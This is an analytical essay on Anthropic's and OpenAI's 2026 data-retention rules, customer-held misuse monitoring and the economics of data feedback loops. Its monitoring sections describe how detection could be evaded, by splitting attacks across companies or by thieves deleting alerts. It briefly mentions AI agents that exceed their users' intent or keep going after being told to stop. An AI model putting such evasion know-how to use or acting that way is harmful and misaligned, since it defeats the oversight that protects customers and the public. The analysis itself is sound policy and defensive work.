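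*While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a consultant who helps companies adopt AI as saying that many firms had an "almost allergic reaction" to Anthropic's data retention requirement. He also said the industry as a whole had rejected it. He spoke anonymously because his company works closely with Anthropic. That relationship gives him some knowledge of the matter and no obvious reason to exaggerate, but his account is still one person's impression.

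The fullest account of why regulated firms objected comes from Anthropic itself. While designing a replacement it consulted more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* sets out what it heard:

- A company that lets a new supplier hold its data may have to notify all of its own customers and amend their contracts.
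- Rules restrict who may see some material, such as privileged legal documents or reports on the safety of drugs, so an Anthropic employee can't review a flagged conversation that contains it.
- Firms doubted that Anthropic's automated monitoring would meet the standards their regulators set.

None of these objections depends on whether Anthropic is trustworthy. Anthropic had already promised not to train on the data, but that promise doesn't resolve them. A short storage period doesn't resolve them either, because a firm must amend its contracts whether the supplier keeps the data for 30 days or a year.

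Storage also brings a legal risk. In 2025 a court hearing The New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order didn't affect ZDR customers, because it had never stored their data. The DeepLearning.AI article cites the case to show that customers are better protected when a supplier never stores their data than when it only promises not to train on it.

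One service company quoted in Anthropic's announcement said the replacement would let it use AI in parts of its business where it couldn't before. Anthropic chose which customers to quote, so the praise is weak evidence, but the comment suggests that some firms were deciding which work to give Anthropic rather than whether to be customers at all. The sensitive share σ in the game may be better understood as a share of the work than as a share of the companies.

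### OpenAI's reply

Anthropic predicted in the August risk report that the rule would be unpopular and would endanger its business, "especially if competitors do not follow", but maintained that storage was essential for detecting sophisticated attacks (Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*). A strict developer in the game also earns much less if its rival stays loose.

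OpenAI responded five days later, on August 19, with *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), which promised that eligible customers could keep using OpenAI's most advanced models without having their data stored. Without naming Anthropic, it said that some recent deployments had required customers to let their provider keep sensitive content, which conflicted with many organizations' obligations. OpenAI competed with Anthropic by keeping its own terms unchanged and advertising that they were looser.

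The two companies agreed about the danger, though. OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, told reporters that risks increasingly emerge over several interactions. She gave the example of someone who asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. OpenAI was therefore testing Private Safety Processing (PSP), a form of customer-held monitoring that looks for such patterns without showing OpenAI's staff the content.

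The next day, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had its own alternative, and Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, appeared to confirm the report on X. According to The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data*, he said the company had been working with more than 100 customers on a system that would leave the data on infrastructure they owned. Anthropic couldn't have consulted that many customers in a day, so the work must have started before OpenAI's post. The post may have influenced when Anthropic spoke about its plan, but it can't have prompted the plan.

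### What Anthropic changed, and what it kept

Around September 1, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which keeps the stored data in the customer's own cloud account. Automated systems look for signs of serious misuse and send warnings to the customer, and Anthropic's staff don't need to read anything. EFS wasn't ready when it was announced, so eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ZDR until it was.

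EFS reached its first customers in late November, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026). Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) called this a softening of the policy. That description is fair, but storage for at least 30 days was still the default for every Fable and Mythos model, including Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had added to the list on November 9.

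Anthropic offers temporary ZDR on the Fable models only to organizations it judges eligible, and only for their own internal business applications. A company that builds a product on Claude and sells it to banks can't automatically pass ZDR on to them, though Anthropic has agreed terms for this for certain products. Real-time safety checks still run on all traffic, and Anthropic can change or withdraw the arrangement, for instance in response to misuse. Anthropic still told organizations that had ZDR but received no notice of eligibility to turn on storage if they wanted the newest models, as it had in June.

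### The rights OpenAI kept

An early November version of OpenAI's developer documentation describes four arrangements for customers approved for zero data retention (ZDR), two of which OpenAI can impose. This is more complicated than OpenAI's August post, which suggests simply that Anthropic demands data and OpenAI doesn't.

| Arrangement | Where OpenAI's customers' content goes | Who may read it | When it applies |
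|---|---|---|---|
| ZDR | Not stored after processing | Nobody at OpenAI | Customer applies and OpenAI approves |
| ZDR with PSP | Storage the customer controls | Automated systems; the customer | Customer sets up the storage and meets other requirements |
| Private Retention with PSP | Encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure | Automated systems; staff only if the law requires it | OpenAI gives a specific customer written notice for particular models |
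| Safety Retention | OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag | OpenAI's staff | As above, if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks |

The exception for images that may show child sexual abuse applies throughout.

OpenAI must show a safety need before it imposes Safety Retention, but it states no condition for Private Retention except advance written notice. It could in principle withdraw ZDR on a new model from many customers by writing to each of them. Those customers would still be better protected than under Anthropic's June rule, because OpenAI's staff couldn't ordinarily read the stored content. But they could no longer say that their provider doesn't hold their data, and regulated firms had objected to Anthropic's rule for that reason.

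OpenAI may never use this right widely. It promised customers predictability in its August post, and suddenly withdrawing ZDR would undermine that promise. But the right makes it easier for OpenAI to match a stricter rival later, since it wouldn't have to renegotiate contracts first.

By November, OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms differed much less than they had in June. Both companies offered zero data retention (ZDR) to approved customers, could withdraw it, and were introducing customer-held monitoring. The main difference was the default on the newest models, where OpenAI's approved customers had ZDR unless OpenAI withdrew it in writing, while Anthropic stored its approved customers' data unless it exempted them in writing.

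### Other developers and the clouds

No other large developer seems to have copied the June rule. The analyst firm Constellation Research called it a "big unforced error", especially because OpenAI and other rivals had kept zero data retention (ZDR) (*Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*). For most Gemini models, Google's terms for large customers remained looser than Anthropic's.

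OpenAI's advantage depended on where customers bought its models, and was clearest for those who bought directly or through Amazon. The models arrived on Google's cloud in October without ZDR, so for a bank that could buy only there, OpenAI's terms would have been no looser than Anthropic's. If Anthropic had judged the bank eligible for temporary ZDR, Claude's terms might have been looser than OpenAI's.

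### How well the game fits

OpenAI kept its looser terms for the ten weeks up to August 19 and then confirmed that it would continue to offer them. Under the game's illustrative costs, this choice implies that more than 24% of the profit at stake came from retention-sensitive customers. The real threshold could be much lower if OpenAI expected that little of the misuse moving from Anthropic would harm its own business, since it would then have had less reason to match Anthropic's requirement.

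The game also predicts that a sensitive customer leaves when c > g + s, where c is the cost of storage to the customer, g is the capability lead and s is the switching cost. For regulated firms, c was high, and Fable 5's lead was small by the end of August, even in the figures Anthropic published in *Made with Fable 5.1*. The table compares Fable 5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model. Higher scores are better on every test.

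| Test | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 42.0% | 37.3% | 52.3% |
| CursorBench 3.2.0 (coding) | 70.5% | 67.2% | 70.0% |
| GDPval-AA v2 (knowledge work) | 1723 | 1711 | 1824 |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 17.1% | 19.6% | 26.9% |

Fable 5's safeguards lowered some of its scores by blocking certain tasks or passing them to an Opus model. Customers used the model with the same safeguards, so the scores are a reasonable guide to what they were buying.

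The storage rule didn't apply to Opus 5, so a bank with ZDR could refuse Fable 5, use Opus 5 under its existing agreement and get better results on three of these four tests. Its switching cost would have been close to zero. For such a customer, g + s was near zero or negative, so even a mild dislike of storage was enough to keep it away from Fable 5.

The two-developer game leaves out this possibility, because it gives each developer only one model. In the game, a customer who rejects the strict developer's terms goes to the rival. In this case the customer could also fall back on one of the strict developer's other models, which costs the developer far less. Suppose that the sensitive share is 0.3 and that a sensitive customer brings in 1 if it uses the newest model and 0.7 if it uses an older one. If all 15 of the strict developer's sensitive customers fall back, it earns 35 + 10.5 − 2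 = 43.5, which is more than the 40 it would earn by loosening. If a fraction x of them go to the rival instead, it earns

43.5 − 10.5x.

This stays above 40 as long as x is less than a third. A developer with a good older model can therefore keep a strict rule on its newest one even if every sensitive customer rejects the rule, as long as most of them stay with the company. Low use of Fable 5 would also not be enough by itself to show that Anthropic lost much money.

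In the game, Anthropic could respond to a rival that kept looser terms only by keeping its rule or going back to ZDR. Anthropic found a third option, customer-held monitoring, which is better than both if it keeps most of the safety benefit and drives away no customers. When both developers have the same terms, each has a misuse cost of 4 under full storage and 10 under ZDR. If customer-held monitoring brings that cost to 6, two developers that both use it earn 44 each, compared with 40 each under plain ZDR. OpenAI had the same reason to want such a system and announced one first. The figure of 6 is an assumption, and whether the monitoring keeps that much of the safety benefit is an open question.

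### Evidence from sales

In the game, lost business causes the retreat, but there is little direct evidence that Anthropic lost any. Shortly before the change, Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, guessed on an earnings call that Anthropic would alter its stance because "they'll see it in the revenue". He was right that Anthropic would change course and offer something resembling ZDR. But he didn't have Anthropic's sales figures, so his forecast is evidence of what an informed customer expected, not of why Anthropic acted.

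The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, refers in passing to Fable 5's "relatively low adoption rate" but gives no number. Even if adoption was low, the storage rule is only one of several possible causes:

- Fable 5 was unavailable from June 12 to July 1 because of a suspension that began three days after its launch. Customers who had planned to test it may have moved on to something else.
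- It was expensive, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. (A token is a short piece of text.) Anthropic included it in several subscription plans at first but planned to charge those users for it after June 22.
- Its safeguards often blocked harmless requests in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic later reduced these errors substantially, which suggests that customers had complained.
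- Opus 5 was as good or better for many purposes.

The recovery would be just as hard to interpret. Anthropic presented Fable 5.1 as an answer to complaints about price, data retention and safeguards, and it changed all three at once. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) notes that the base price stayed the same, but Anthropic cut the price of rereading text the model had already processed by 75%. Anthropic estimated that this made typical work about 25% cheaper and some long automated tasks up to 45% cheaper. The new model also performed much better, scoring 52.6% on a test of scientific research tasks, compared with 24.7% for Fable 5. If sales rose in September, the return of ZDR for some customers might explain little of the increase.

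Rivals were also forcing prices down, according to Constellation Research, which named Google, OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta and open models. Anthropic had several ways to win customers back, and changing its data terms may have been the easiest, since only a minority of customers had ever had ZDR.

### A defeat or a planned improvement

Anthropic says it introduced storage because the new models required it, learned that regulated firms couldn't accept it, and worked with them on a better design. Much of the record supports this. The February goal already mentioned keeping ZDR use safe, work on EFS began before OpenAI's reply, and EFS still requires the data to be kept, only somewhere else. Anthropic also still aims to build, by January 2027, a system that investigates attacks across many users and interactions with little or no human help. It would have little use for such a system if it had given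 up on watching traffic over time.

The temporary ZDR is harder to reconcile with that account. Anthropic had called storage essential, and it wrote in the announcement restoring ZDR that effective detection requires keeping data for a meaningful period. Yet from September, before the replacement was ready, it let eligible customers use its best public model with no stored data. Those customers included the kind of large enterprise whose stolen credentials Anthropic had said were hard to detect without monitoring. If safety had been the only consideration, Anthropic could have kept the June rule for three more months and moved customers directly to EFS.

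Anthropic may have judged the gap tolerable. It chose who was eligible, limited them to internal uses, kept its real-time checks running and could withdraw the exemption. Vetted customers probably produce less misuse than the average account, so exempting them gives up less safety than their traffic suggests. But the same was true in June, when Anthropic decided against an exemption. Since then, the risks of misuse hadn't obviously fallen, but customers had objected and OpenAI had publicly offered them an alternative.

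So commercial pressure probably explains the temporary ZDR, and perhaps the date of the announcement, better than it explains EFS. Shortly before the June launch, Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public, which gave it an extra reason to satisfy banks quickly. Some form of EFS might well have appeared without any pressure from OpenAI, although a company has less reason to spend months redesigning a safeguard for customers who have nowhere else to go.

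Anthropic could settle much of this by comparing uptake of Fable 5 among customers with and without ZDR, and it presumably has the figures. The June rule changed the terms only for customers with ZDR, while the suspension, the price and the blocked requests affected both groups. If the two groups took up the model at similar rates, the rule did little commercial harm. If customers with ZDR lagged behind and then caught up after September 1, the rule had been reducing use of Anthropic's newest model. To work out how much revenue it lost, Anthropic would also need to know how many of those customers used Opus in the meantime and how many went to OpenAI.

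## Monitoring that leaves the data with the customer

Banks and law firms didn't want a supplier to hold their data, while Anthropic wanted records it could search for misuse. These aims conflict only if the same company must both store and analyse the records. Under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing (PSP) and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), the customer keeps the records, and automated systems from the developer or a cloud company search them.

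This kind of monitoring still requires someone to keep a record. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), points out that a system can't detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. Both companies describe their designs as compatible with zero data retention (ZDR), but "zero" refers only to what the provider keeps.

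### How OpenAI's system works

OpenAI already checks each ZDR customer's interactions one at a time. PSP adds a check across related interactions. As OpenAI describes the main version, it works like this:

1. The customer sets up storage that it controls, which holds the content of its requests.
2. OpenAI's automated systems read this content and look for patterns, such as someone repeatedly probing the safeguards, several accounts working together, or an AI agent that carries on after its user tells it to stop.
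3. If they find a risk, the customer receives a full alert. OpenAI learns only the category and severity.
4. OpenAI uses that signal to decide whether to enforce its rules.
5. The customer investigates with its own records. To appeal, it can choose to send OpenAI some of the content.

If the system wrongly flags a law firm's work, the last step may force the firm to show OpenAI the confidential material it was trying to protect or argue its case without the best evidence.

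In the other version, OpenAI stores the content. In August it said the customer would control the encryption keys and its staff would have no copy. OpenAI's later documentation, which calls this version Private Retention, doesn't mention who holds the keys. That matters because the terms allow human review when the law requires it, and OpenAI's staff couldn't do this if only the customer could decrypt the logs.

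Private Retention may also keep an incomplete record. For at least two of its API services, OpenAI says it may retain flagged content and a sample of requests. A sample is weak protection against an attack whose steps each look harmless. If OpenAI kept a random half of all unflagged requests, it would have every step of a five-step attack only about 3% of the time, though it might recognise the attack from fewer steps.

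### How Anthropic's system works

A company that wants EFS has to apply, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* warns that applying doesn't guarantee access. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes what happens once a customer is in:

1. The customer sets up storage in its own Amazon or Google cloud account, decides who may open it and turns on logging.
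2. The customer's prompts and Claude's answers go to that storage. Once they are there, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy.
3. Automated systems look for patterns of misuse across requests, and for agents that exceed what their users intended, for instance by breaking into an internal database.
4. If they find something, they create a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team can load it into the software it uses for other security alerts.
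5. The team reads the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*.

The customer can encrypt the data with its own key. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* explains how this works across its products. The key stays in the customer's cloud account, and the cloud company's audit log records each time Anthropic uses it. The customer can therefore check when Anthropic's systems used the key, but the log wouldn't show the results of any analysis of the data.

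Pogorelec illustrates the need for the third step with an operation from Anthropic's September threat report. The operation targeted about 50 organisations and used an AI agent that handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

On Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data stays in its environment. Anthropic also lists three parts of EFS that customers can adopt separately: customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review. A company could therefore move the data to its own account and still let Anthropic's staff review what the system flags.

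Customers give up some features under EFS. Anthropic refuses new batch jobs, which process many requests together. A customer that uses its own key also loses structured outputs (answers in a fixed format that other software can process) on the Fable and Mythos models. Like ordinary ZDR, EFS doesn't cover features such as file storage, and customers can't rely on the API to block them. A programmer at a bank could use one by mistake and leave data with Anthropic under its ordinary terms.

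### The two systems in December 2026

| | OpenAI's PSP (ZDR version) | Anthropic's EFS |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | Storage the customer controls | The customer's Amazon or Google cloud storage |
| Who holds the keys | OpenAI's August post specifies customer-held keys only for content that OpenAI stores | The customer, if it chooses to use its own |
| Who runs the monitoring | OpenAI | Anthropic, or the cloud company on some platforms |
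| What the developer learns | Category and severity | What the customer reports back; Anthropic's announcement mentions no automatic signal |
| Who investigates | The customer | The customer |
| Enforcement and appeal | OpenAI decides from the signal; the customer may share content to appeal | The customer handles the case; the announcement describes no appeal process |
| Cost | The customer provides the storage; OpenAI's post gives no price | No fee from Anthropic; the customer pays its cloud bill |
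| Eligibility | OpenAI's approval for ZDR, plus technical requirements | Anthropic's approval |
| Status | In OpenAI's documentation for approved customers, after tests with early customers | Public beta since November 23; not yet on Microsoft Foundry |

The cloud bill includes charges for reading, writing and transferring data as well as storing it. Both systems are for business customers. PSP doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had ZDR, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

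### A third option in the game

In the two-developer game with a sensitive share σ of 0.3 and a margin m of 1, a developer facing a loose rival earned 33 by staying strict and 40 by loosening its terms.

Now let it choose customer-held monitoring instead, at the same total cost of 6 as before, but split into 5 for misuse and 1 for building and running the system. If sensitive customers accept it as equal to ZDR, none of them leave, and the developer earns

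50 − 5 − 1 = 44.

The table gives a developer's payoff for each combination of policies, assuming the misuse cost of customer-held monitoring is 5 whatever the rival does.

| Developer's own policy | Rival strict | Rival loose | Rival uses customer-held monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 46 | 33 | 31 |
| Loose | 49 | 40 | 40 at most |
| Customer-held monitoring | 59 | 44 | 44 |

A developer with customer-held monitoring earns 59 against a strict rival because it wins the rival's 15 sensitive customers and still monitors for abuse. A loose developer no longer wins any customers from a rival with customer-held monitoring, and it earns less than 40 if abusers move to it. Customer-held monitoring is therefore each developer's best choice whatever its rival does, so both adopt it, each earns 44, and they are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma.

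Customer-held monitoring can also displace stricter terms that would otherwise have lasted. At σ = 0.1, both developers stayed strict in the original game and earned 46. With the new option, one of them can earn 55 − 6 = 49 by switching. The other then earns 41 if it stays strict and 44 if it follows, so both end up at 44, and the misuse cost of each rises from 4 to 5. Sensitive customers are better off, but the developers earn slightly less and catch less abuse. Switching away from strict terms is profitable whenever 50σ is more than 2, so the sensitive share only has to exceed 4%.

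These results depend on how well the monitoring works. If the misuse cost under monitoring is M, the developer earns 49 − M against a loose rival, so its advantage over loosening disappears when M reaches 9. Full storage cuts the misuse cost from 10 to 4, and customer-held monitoring needs to achieve only slightly more than a sixth of that reduction to be worth building. A developer could therefore profit from a fairly poor monitor, especially if outsiders can't tell it from a good one.

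The advantage also disappears if enough sensitive customers don't accept the design as equal to ZDR. With M at 5, the developer's earnings fall back to 40 if 4 of its 15 sensitive customers leave for the loose rival. If all 15 leave, it earns 29, less than the 33 it would earn with ordinary strict terms. With M at 7, its earnings fall back to 40 if only 2 leave.

### Is it as private as zero data retention?

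CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* quotes Anthropic as saying that EFS gives customers the same privacy as ZDR. The design answers the main objections regulated firms raised, because no new supplier holds the data and only the customer's own staff need to read privileged material. Wells Fargo, which helped shape the system, said it met the bank's request to keep custody of its data while Anthropic operates the detection. Anthropic selected that endorsement, but it is specific and comes from the kind of customer most likely to refuse.

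Still, a program has to decrypt the data to search it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* distinguishes between hiding data from a developer's employees and hiding it from the developer's systems, and only the first is available. The customer's key keeps out people who lack permission to use it, but the monitoring program has that permission. How much this matters is debatable, since a customer already lets the developer's computers process every prompt to get an answer.

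A bigger difference may be that the record exists at all. Under plain ZDR, if a customer chose not to log its prompts, nobody had them. With customer-held monitoring, recent prompts and answers sit in the customer's cloud account, where a hacker could steal them or a court could order the customer to produce them. By September, neither developer had addressed whether someone suing the developer could also obtain those logs. The monitoring changes little for a bank that already logs its employees' use of AI, but it could give a law firm that deliberately keeps no log a reason to choose a supplier that still offers plain ZDR.

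### What the developer can no longer see

Under EFS, the customer's security team takes over from Anthropic's reviewers, who could open flagged conversations from any customer. The team is better placed to know, for example, whether alarming requests came from an authorised test of the company's defences. But it sees only its own company's cases, so it may not recognise a technique that attackers have just used elsewhere. In Gogia's view, ZDR moves the burden of investigation to the customer rather than removing it.

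The developer also has less data to learn from. Anthropic doesn't train its models or classifiers on the EFS data, so it can't use those conversations to correct false alarms. It depends on customers' reports, and a busy security team may not report much.

Abuse that spreads across customers is harder to catch. Suppose an attacker steals API keys from five companies and sends a fifth of an operation through each. Monitoring within each company might find nothing unusual. If it raised an alert at all five, OpenAI would see five signals of the same category and severity, which wouldn't be enough to show that one person was behind them. Both developers' systems can compare accounts within one company, but neither developer's announcement explains how its system would connect activity at different companies. A developer could compare coded fingerprints of suspicious requests, for instance, but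 more information would then have to leave each customer's storage.

EFS also divides the evidence by cloud. An attacker who uses Claude through both Amazon and Google leaves traces in two environments, and a different company monitors each.

When the customer is the attacker, the system sends the alert to the wrong party. A dishonest customer can ignore a Safety Case or report it as a false alarm. OpenAI would still learn the category and severity and could act on them, but it would have to choose between punishing a customer without seeing the evidence and trusting that customer's account. The customer would also decide what to share in an appeal. A reliable design must therefore prevent customers from deleting or altering records before the monitoring program reads them. Vetting reduces the problem, since a large bank is unlikely to apply for EFS in order to hack someone, but vetting becomes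 less effective as a developer extends the system to more customers.

Customer-held monitoring works better against stolen credentials, because an honest customer wants to catch the thief. Anthropic's system looks for signs of theft and alerts the customer directly. But a thief who gets into both the customer's Claude account and its cloud account could read the stored conversations and perhaps delete the alerts. The customer can lower this risk by keeping the storage and the alerts under separate credentials, but then how well the developer's safeguard works depends on the customer's own security practices.

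### What outsiders can't yet check

Neither developer's announcement gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. The September comparison found that neither had disclosed its specific criteria for classifying activity as a cyberattack or as unsafe, or published an independent audit. It also noted that Anthropic had published a technical paper on its June storage rule but few technical details of EFS. OpenAI has since begun referring customers to a technical white paper on PSP. Gogia thinks the architecture is feasible and that verification is the hard part.

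A fair test would run the same known attacks, mixed with ordinary work, through full storage with human review, customer-held monitoring and plain ZDR. Comparing the share of attacks each one caught would show how much of the benefit of storage customer-held monitoring keeps. Some attacks would need to be spread over several customers, since a test inside one company would miss the main weakness of customer-held monitoring. The developers could publish the results without revealing the exact detection criteria, which attackers could use to avoid being caught.

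Detection rates would help customers too. A bank that has to investigate every alert needs to know how many to expect. Suppose one in 10,000 sessions is harmful, and the system catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. In a million sessions, it would flag 90 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten alerts would be false. These rates are invented, but false alarms usually outnumber real ones when misuse is this rare.

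### Why the designs converged and who can use them

In August, Gogia saw a real difference between the companies. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted to keep the alert and leave the case with the customer. By late November, Anthropic was offering eligible customers much the same arrangement as OpenAI.

In the game, once customer-held monitoring works and customers accept it, adopting it is each developer's best response whatever the other does, so both can arrive at it without an agreement. The developers also had to satisfy similar customers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a risk group for large US banks spent months working out who should hold the data and the keys, what automated review may see and when a person may look. A bank with those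 requirements would presumably make the same demands of any AI supplier. The technical parts were also available, because both developers already supported customer-managed keys on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

Large customers are best placed to use these systems because they tend to have a cloud account with strict access rules, people who manage encryption keys and a security team that can investigate alerts. A small medical practice may be just as concerned about data retention but have none of these. Even if Anthropic accepted its application, the practice would probably need to buy Claude through a company that runs the system on its behalf. Anthropic says it is working to support such third-party services for eligible customers.

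Large developers have an advantage because much of the cost of building the system is the same however many customers use it. Anthropic, for example, had to make EFS work on several clouds. In the game, the build cost of 1 was small for a developer with 50 customers. If a developer had 10 customers and misuse costs a fifth as large, ZDR would cost it 2. Customer-held monitoring would also cost it 2, with 1 from misuse and 1 to build the system, so it would gain nothing by switching. With fewer than 10 customers, it would do better to keep offering plain ZDR.

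## When customer data itself is the prize

Customer data can help a developer catch abuse and improve its models. Conversations show which answers users accept, which they correct and which tasks the model fails at, and a developer can train its next model on those conversations. Storing data for safety reduces the harm from misuse, but training on it may also win customers from rivals, so a developer that doesn't train on customer data risks falling behind on quality.

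Customer data could create a feedback loop, in which more users provide more data, the data improves the model, and the better model attracts more users. Economists have studied such loops in search engines, digital maps and recommendation services. Whether the leader's advantage lasts depends on how quickly extra data stops helping and whether rivals can learn the same things another way.

### Two models of the loop

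Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model two firms that set prices in every period and learn from their past customers. A firm's product is worth

s + f(N)

to a customer, where s is its value without any customer data, N is the number of periods in which the firm has won the market, and f(N) is the value added by what it learned. The key assumption is that learning makes customers willing to pay more and that firms take this into account when they set today's price. Whichever firm wins the first period also wins every later one, because each win adds to its data. But the winner isn't always the firm that starts with more data.

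Suppose an incumbent's data adds 10 to the value of its product and can't add any more. An entrant has no data but a better algorithm, which would add 12 after one period of sales. The two firms are otherwise equal. To win the first period, the entrant has to sell at 10 below cost, and after that it earns 2 in every period. If it values next period's profit at 90% of today's, those future profits are worth 18 now, more than the 10 it loses, so it enters. At 80%, they are worth only 8, so it stays out. A developer with patient investors can therefore overcome a data disadvantage that would keep out one that needs profits soon.

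That example involves learning across users, where one customer's data improves the product for everyone. Learning can also stay with a single user, as when an assistant remembers a customer's projects. This makes it harder for existing customers to switch but doesn't help the firm win new ones. Hagiu and Wright find that the same condition decides which firm wins in both cases, but that the winner earns less when learning stays with each user. Customers foresee becoming tied to the firm, so they demand a better price at the start.

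Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, reach a gloomier result. Their two firms charge users nothing, earn revenue in proportion to their number of users and take turns investing in quality. Raising quality by x costs a firm

γx²/2 + αx(1 − D),

where D is its market share in the previous period, γ reflects how hard it is to innovate and α how much user data helps. With α at 0.5, the second part of the cost is 0.1 per unit of quality for a firm with 80% of the market and 0.4 for its rival with 20%. The leader can therefore match any improvement by the follower more cheaply. Over a long enough time, the market tips towards one firm from almost any starting difference in quality. The follower then gives up investing, and the leader has little reason to continue.

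In Hagiu and Wright's model, the entrant can use low prices to get into the market. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's, the follower can compete only through innovation, which costs it more than it costs the leader. Prüfer and Schottmüller also assume that quality has no upper limit. They acknowledge that if it had one, the follower could catch up as the leader neared that limit.

Both papers consider requiring the leader to share its data. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, sharing removes the cost advantage that makes the market tip, although its overall effect on welfare is ambiguous. Hagiu and Wright find that sharing can hurt customers, because an entrant that expects to receive the data later has less reason to offer low prices now.

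### Diminishing returns

The first million conversations probably teach a developer more than the hundredth million. A simple way to represent this is to let quality rise with the logarithm of data, so that every doubling adds the same amount. Suppose that

quality = 5 × log₂(millions of conversations).

A leader with 64 million conversations then has a quality of 30, and a follower with 16 million has 20. The numbers are illustrative.

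| What happens next | Leader's quality | Follower's quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Both double their data | 35 | 25 | 10 |
| Both add 16 million conversations | 31.6 | 25 | 6.6 |
| Only the leader adds 16 million | 31.6 | 20 | 11.6 |
| Only the leader doubles its data | 35 | 20 | 15 |

If both developers' data grows in proportion to what they already have, the loop keeps the leader ahead but doesn't widen its lead. If both add the same number of conversations, the follower catches up.

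A rival's need to match the leader's data terms depends on how far behind it is. An extra 16 million conversations would add 1.6 points for a rival that already had 64 million, 5 points for one with 16 million and about 20 for one with 1 million. A rival level with the leader could therefore decline to train on its customers' data and lose little, while one far behind would lose much more. But the lagging rival's worse model also leaves it in a weak position to ask customers for their data, so it may have to offer something in return, such as free access.

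### Whether data makes competition stronger

de Cornière and Taylor (2024), in *Data and Competition*, ask whether better data leads a firm to offer its customers more or less. In their model, each firm chooses how much value u to leave to the customer. It earns revenue r(u, x) per customer, where x is the quality of its data. The key assumption is that better data raises this revenue for any given u. If the firm's fixed costs don't depend on u, better data leads it to offer customers more exactly when

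∂² ln r / ∂u ∂x > 0.

The condition is that better data reduces the percentage of revenue a firm gives up when it offers customers slightly more. Suppose a product is worth 10 to a customer, and the firm keeps 4 and leaves the customer 6. Leaving the customer 1 more would cost the firm a quarter of its revenue. If better data makes the product worth 12 and the customer still gets 6, the firm keeps 6, and the same concession costs only a sixth of its revenue. Each customer is now more profitable, and attracting one takes a smaller share of revenue, so the firm competes harder.

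The result can reverse when firms use data to work out how much each customer would pay. In de Cornière and Taylor's model of a shop that sends personalised discounts, data helps the firm capture value that customers would otherwise keep, and the firm offers them a worse deal. Training on conversations fits the earlier case because it improves the product. But a developer could also use those conversations to judge how dependent a customer had become and set that customer's price accordingly, which would fit the discount model.

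Data that benefits customers now may still reduce competition later. An incumbent with better data will make more generous offers if a rival enters, so the rival expects lower profits and may stay away. De Cornière and Taylor point out that, to deter entry, an incumbent could collect more data than it otherwise needs.

### How strong the loop is in AI

Most of the evidence comes from older services. Prüfer and Schottmüller cite research in which a search engine with more users improved faster, even at the scale of the whole web. They also discuss a study by Chiou and Tucker, which found no loss of accuracy when search engines kept their logs for a shorter time. They don't find this surprising, because the companies still had aggregate data on what users clicked. An AI developer might likewise learn much of what it needs from conversations before deleting them. If so, a short storage period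 would do little to weaken the loop.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) argues that economists have done few studies of these data effects and found little empirical support for them. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2025), from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, adds that AI developers can buy training data or use open collections, so access to data doesn't currently keep them out of the market.

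The consultancy Fideres sees signs of consolidation. By its count, the combined share of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini among consumer models rose from around 85% in 2025 to roughly 91% in 2026. A data loop could explain the rise, but so could a famous brand or more computing power. Prüfer and Schottmüller also predict a move towards a single firm, whereas this share is divided among three competitors.

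Claude's ranking is harder to explain if consumer conversations determine a model's quality. ChatGPT has far more consumer users, so OpenAI should have been well ahead, yet Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's index in early December. The data may still matter for particular skills, such as judging what an ordinary user meant by a vague request.

Hagiu and Wright explain in *Is knowledge power?* that customer data gives a weaker advantage if rivals can copy the resulting improvements or find substitute data. Their example is speech recognition, where programs once had to learn each user's voice. Systems trained on existing databases made that mostly unnecessary, and many companies could then enter the market. In AI, a follower can use distillation, which means training its model on a leader's outputs. Those outputs already reflect some of what the leader learned from its users.

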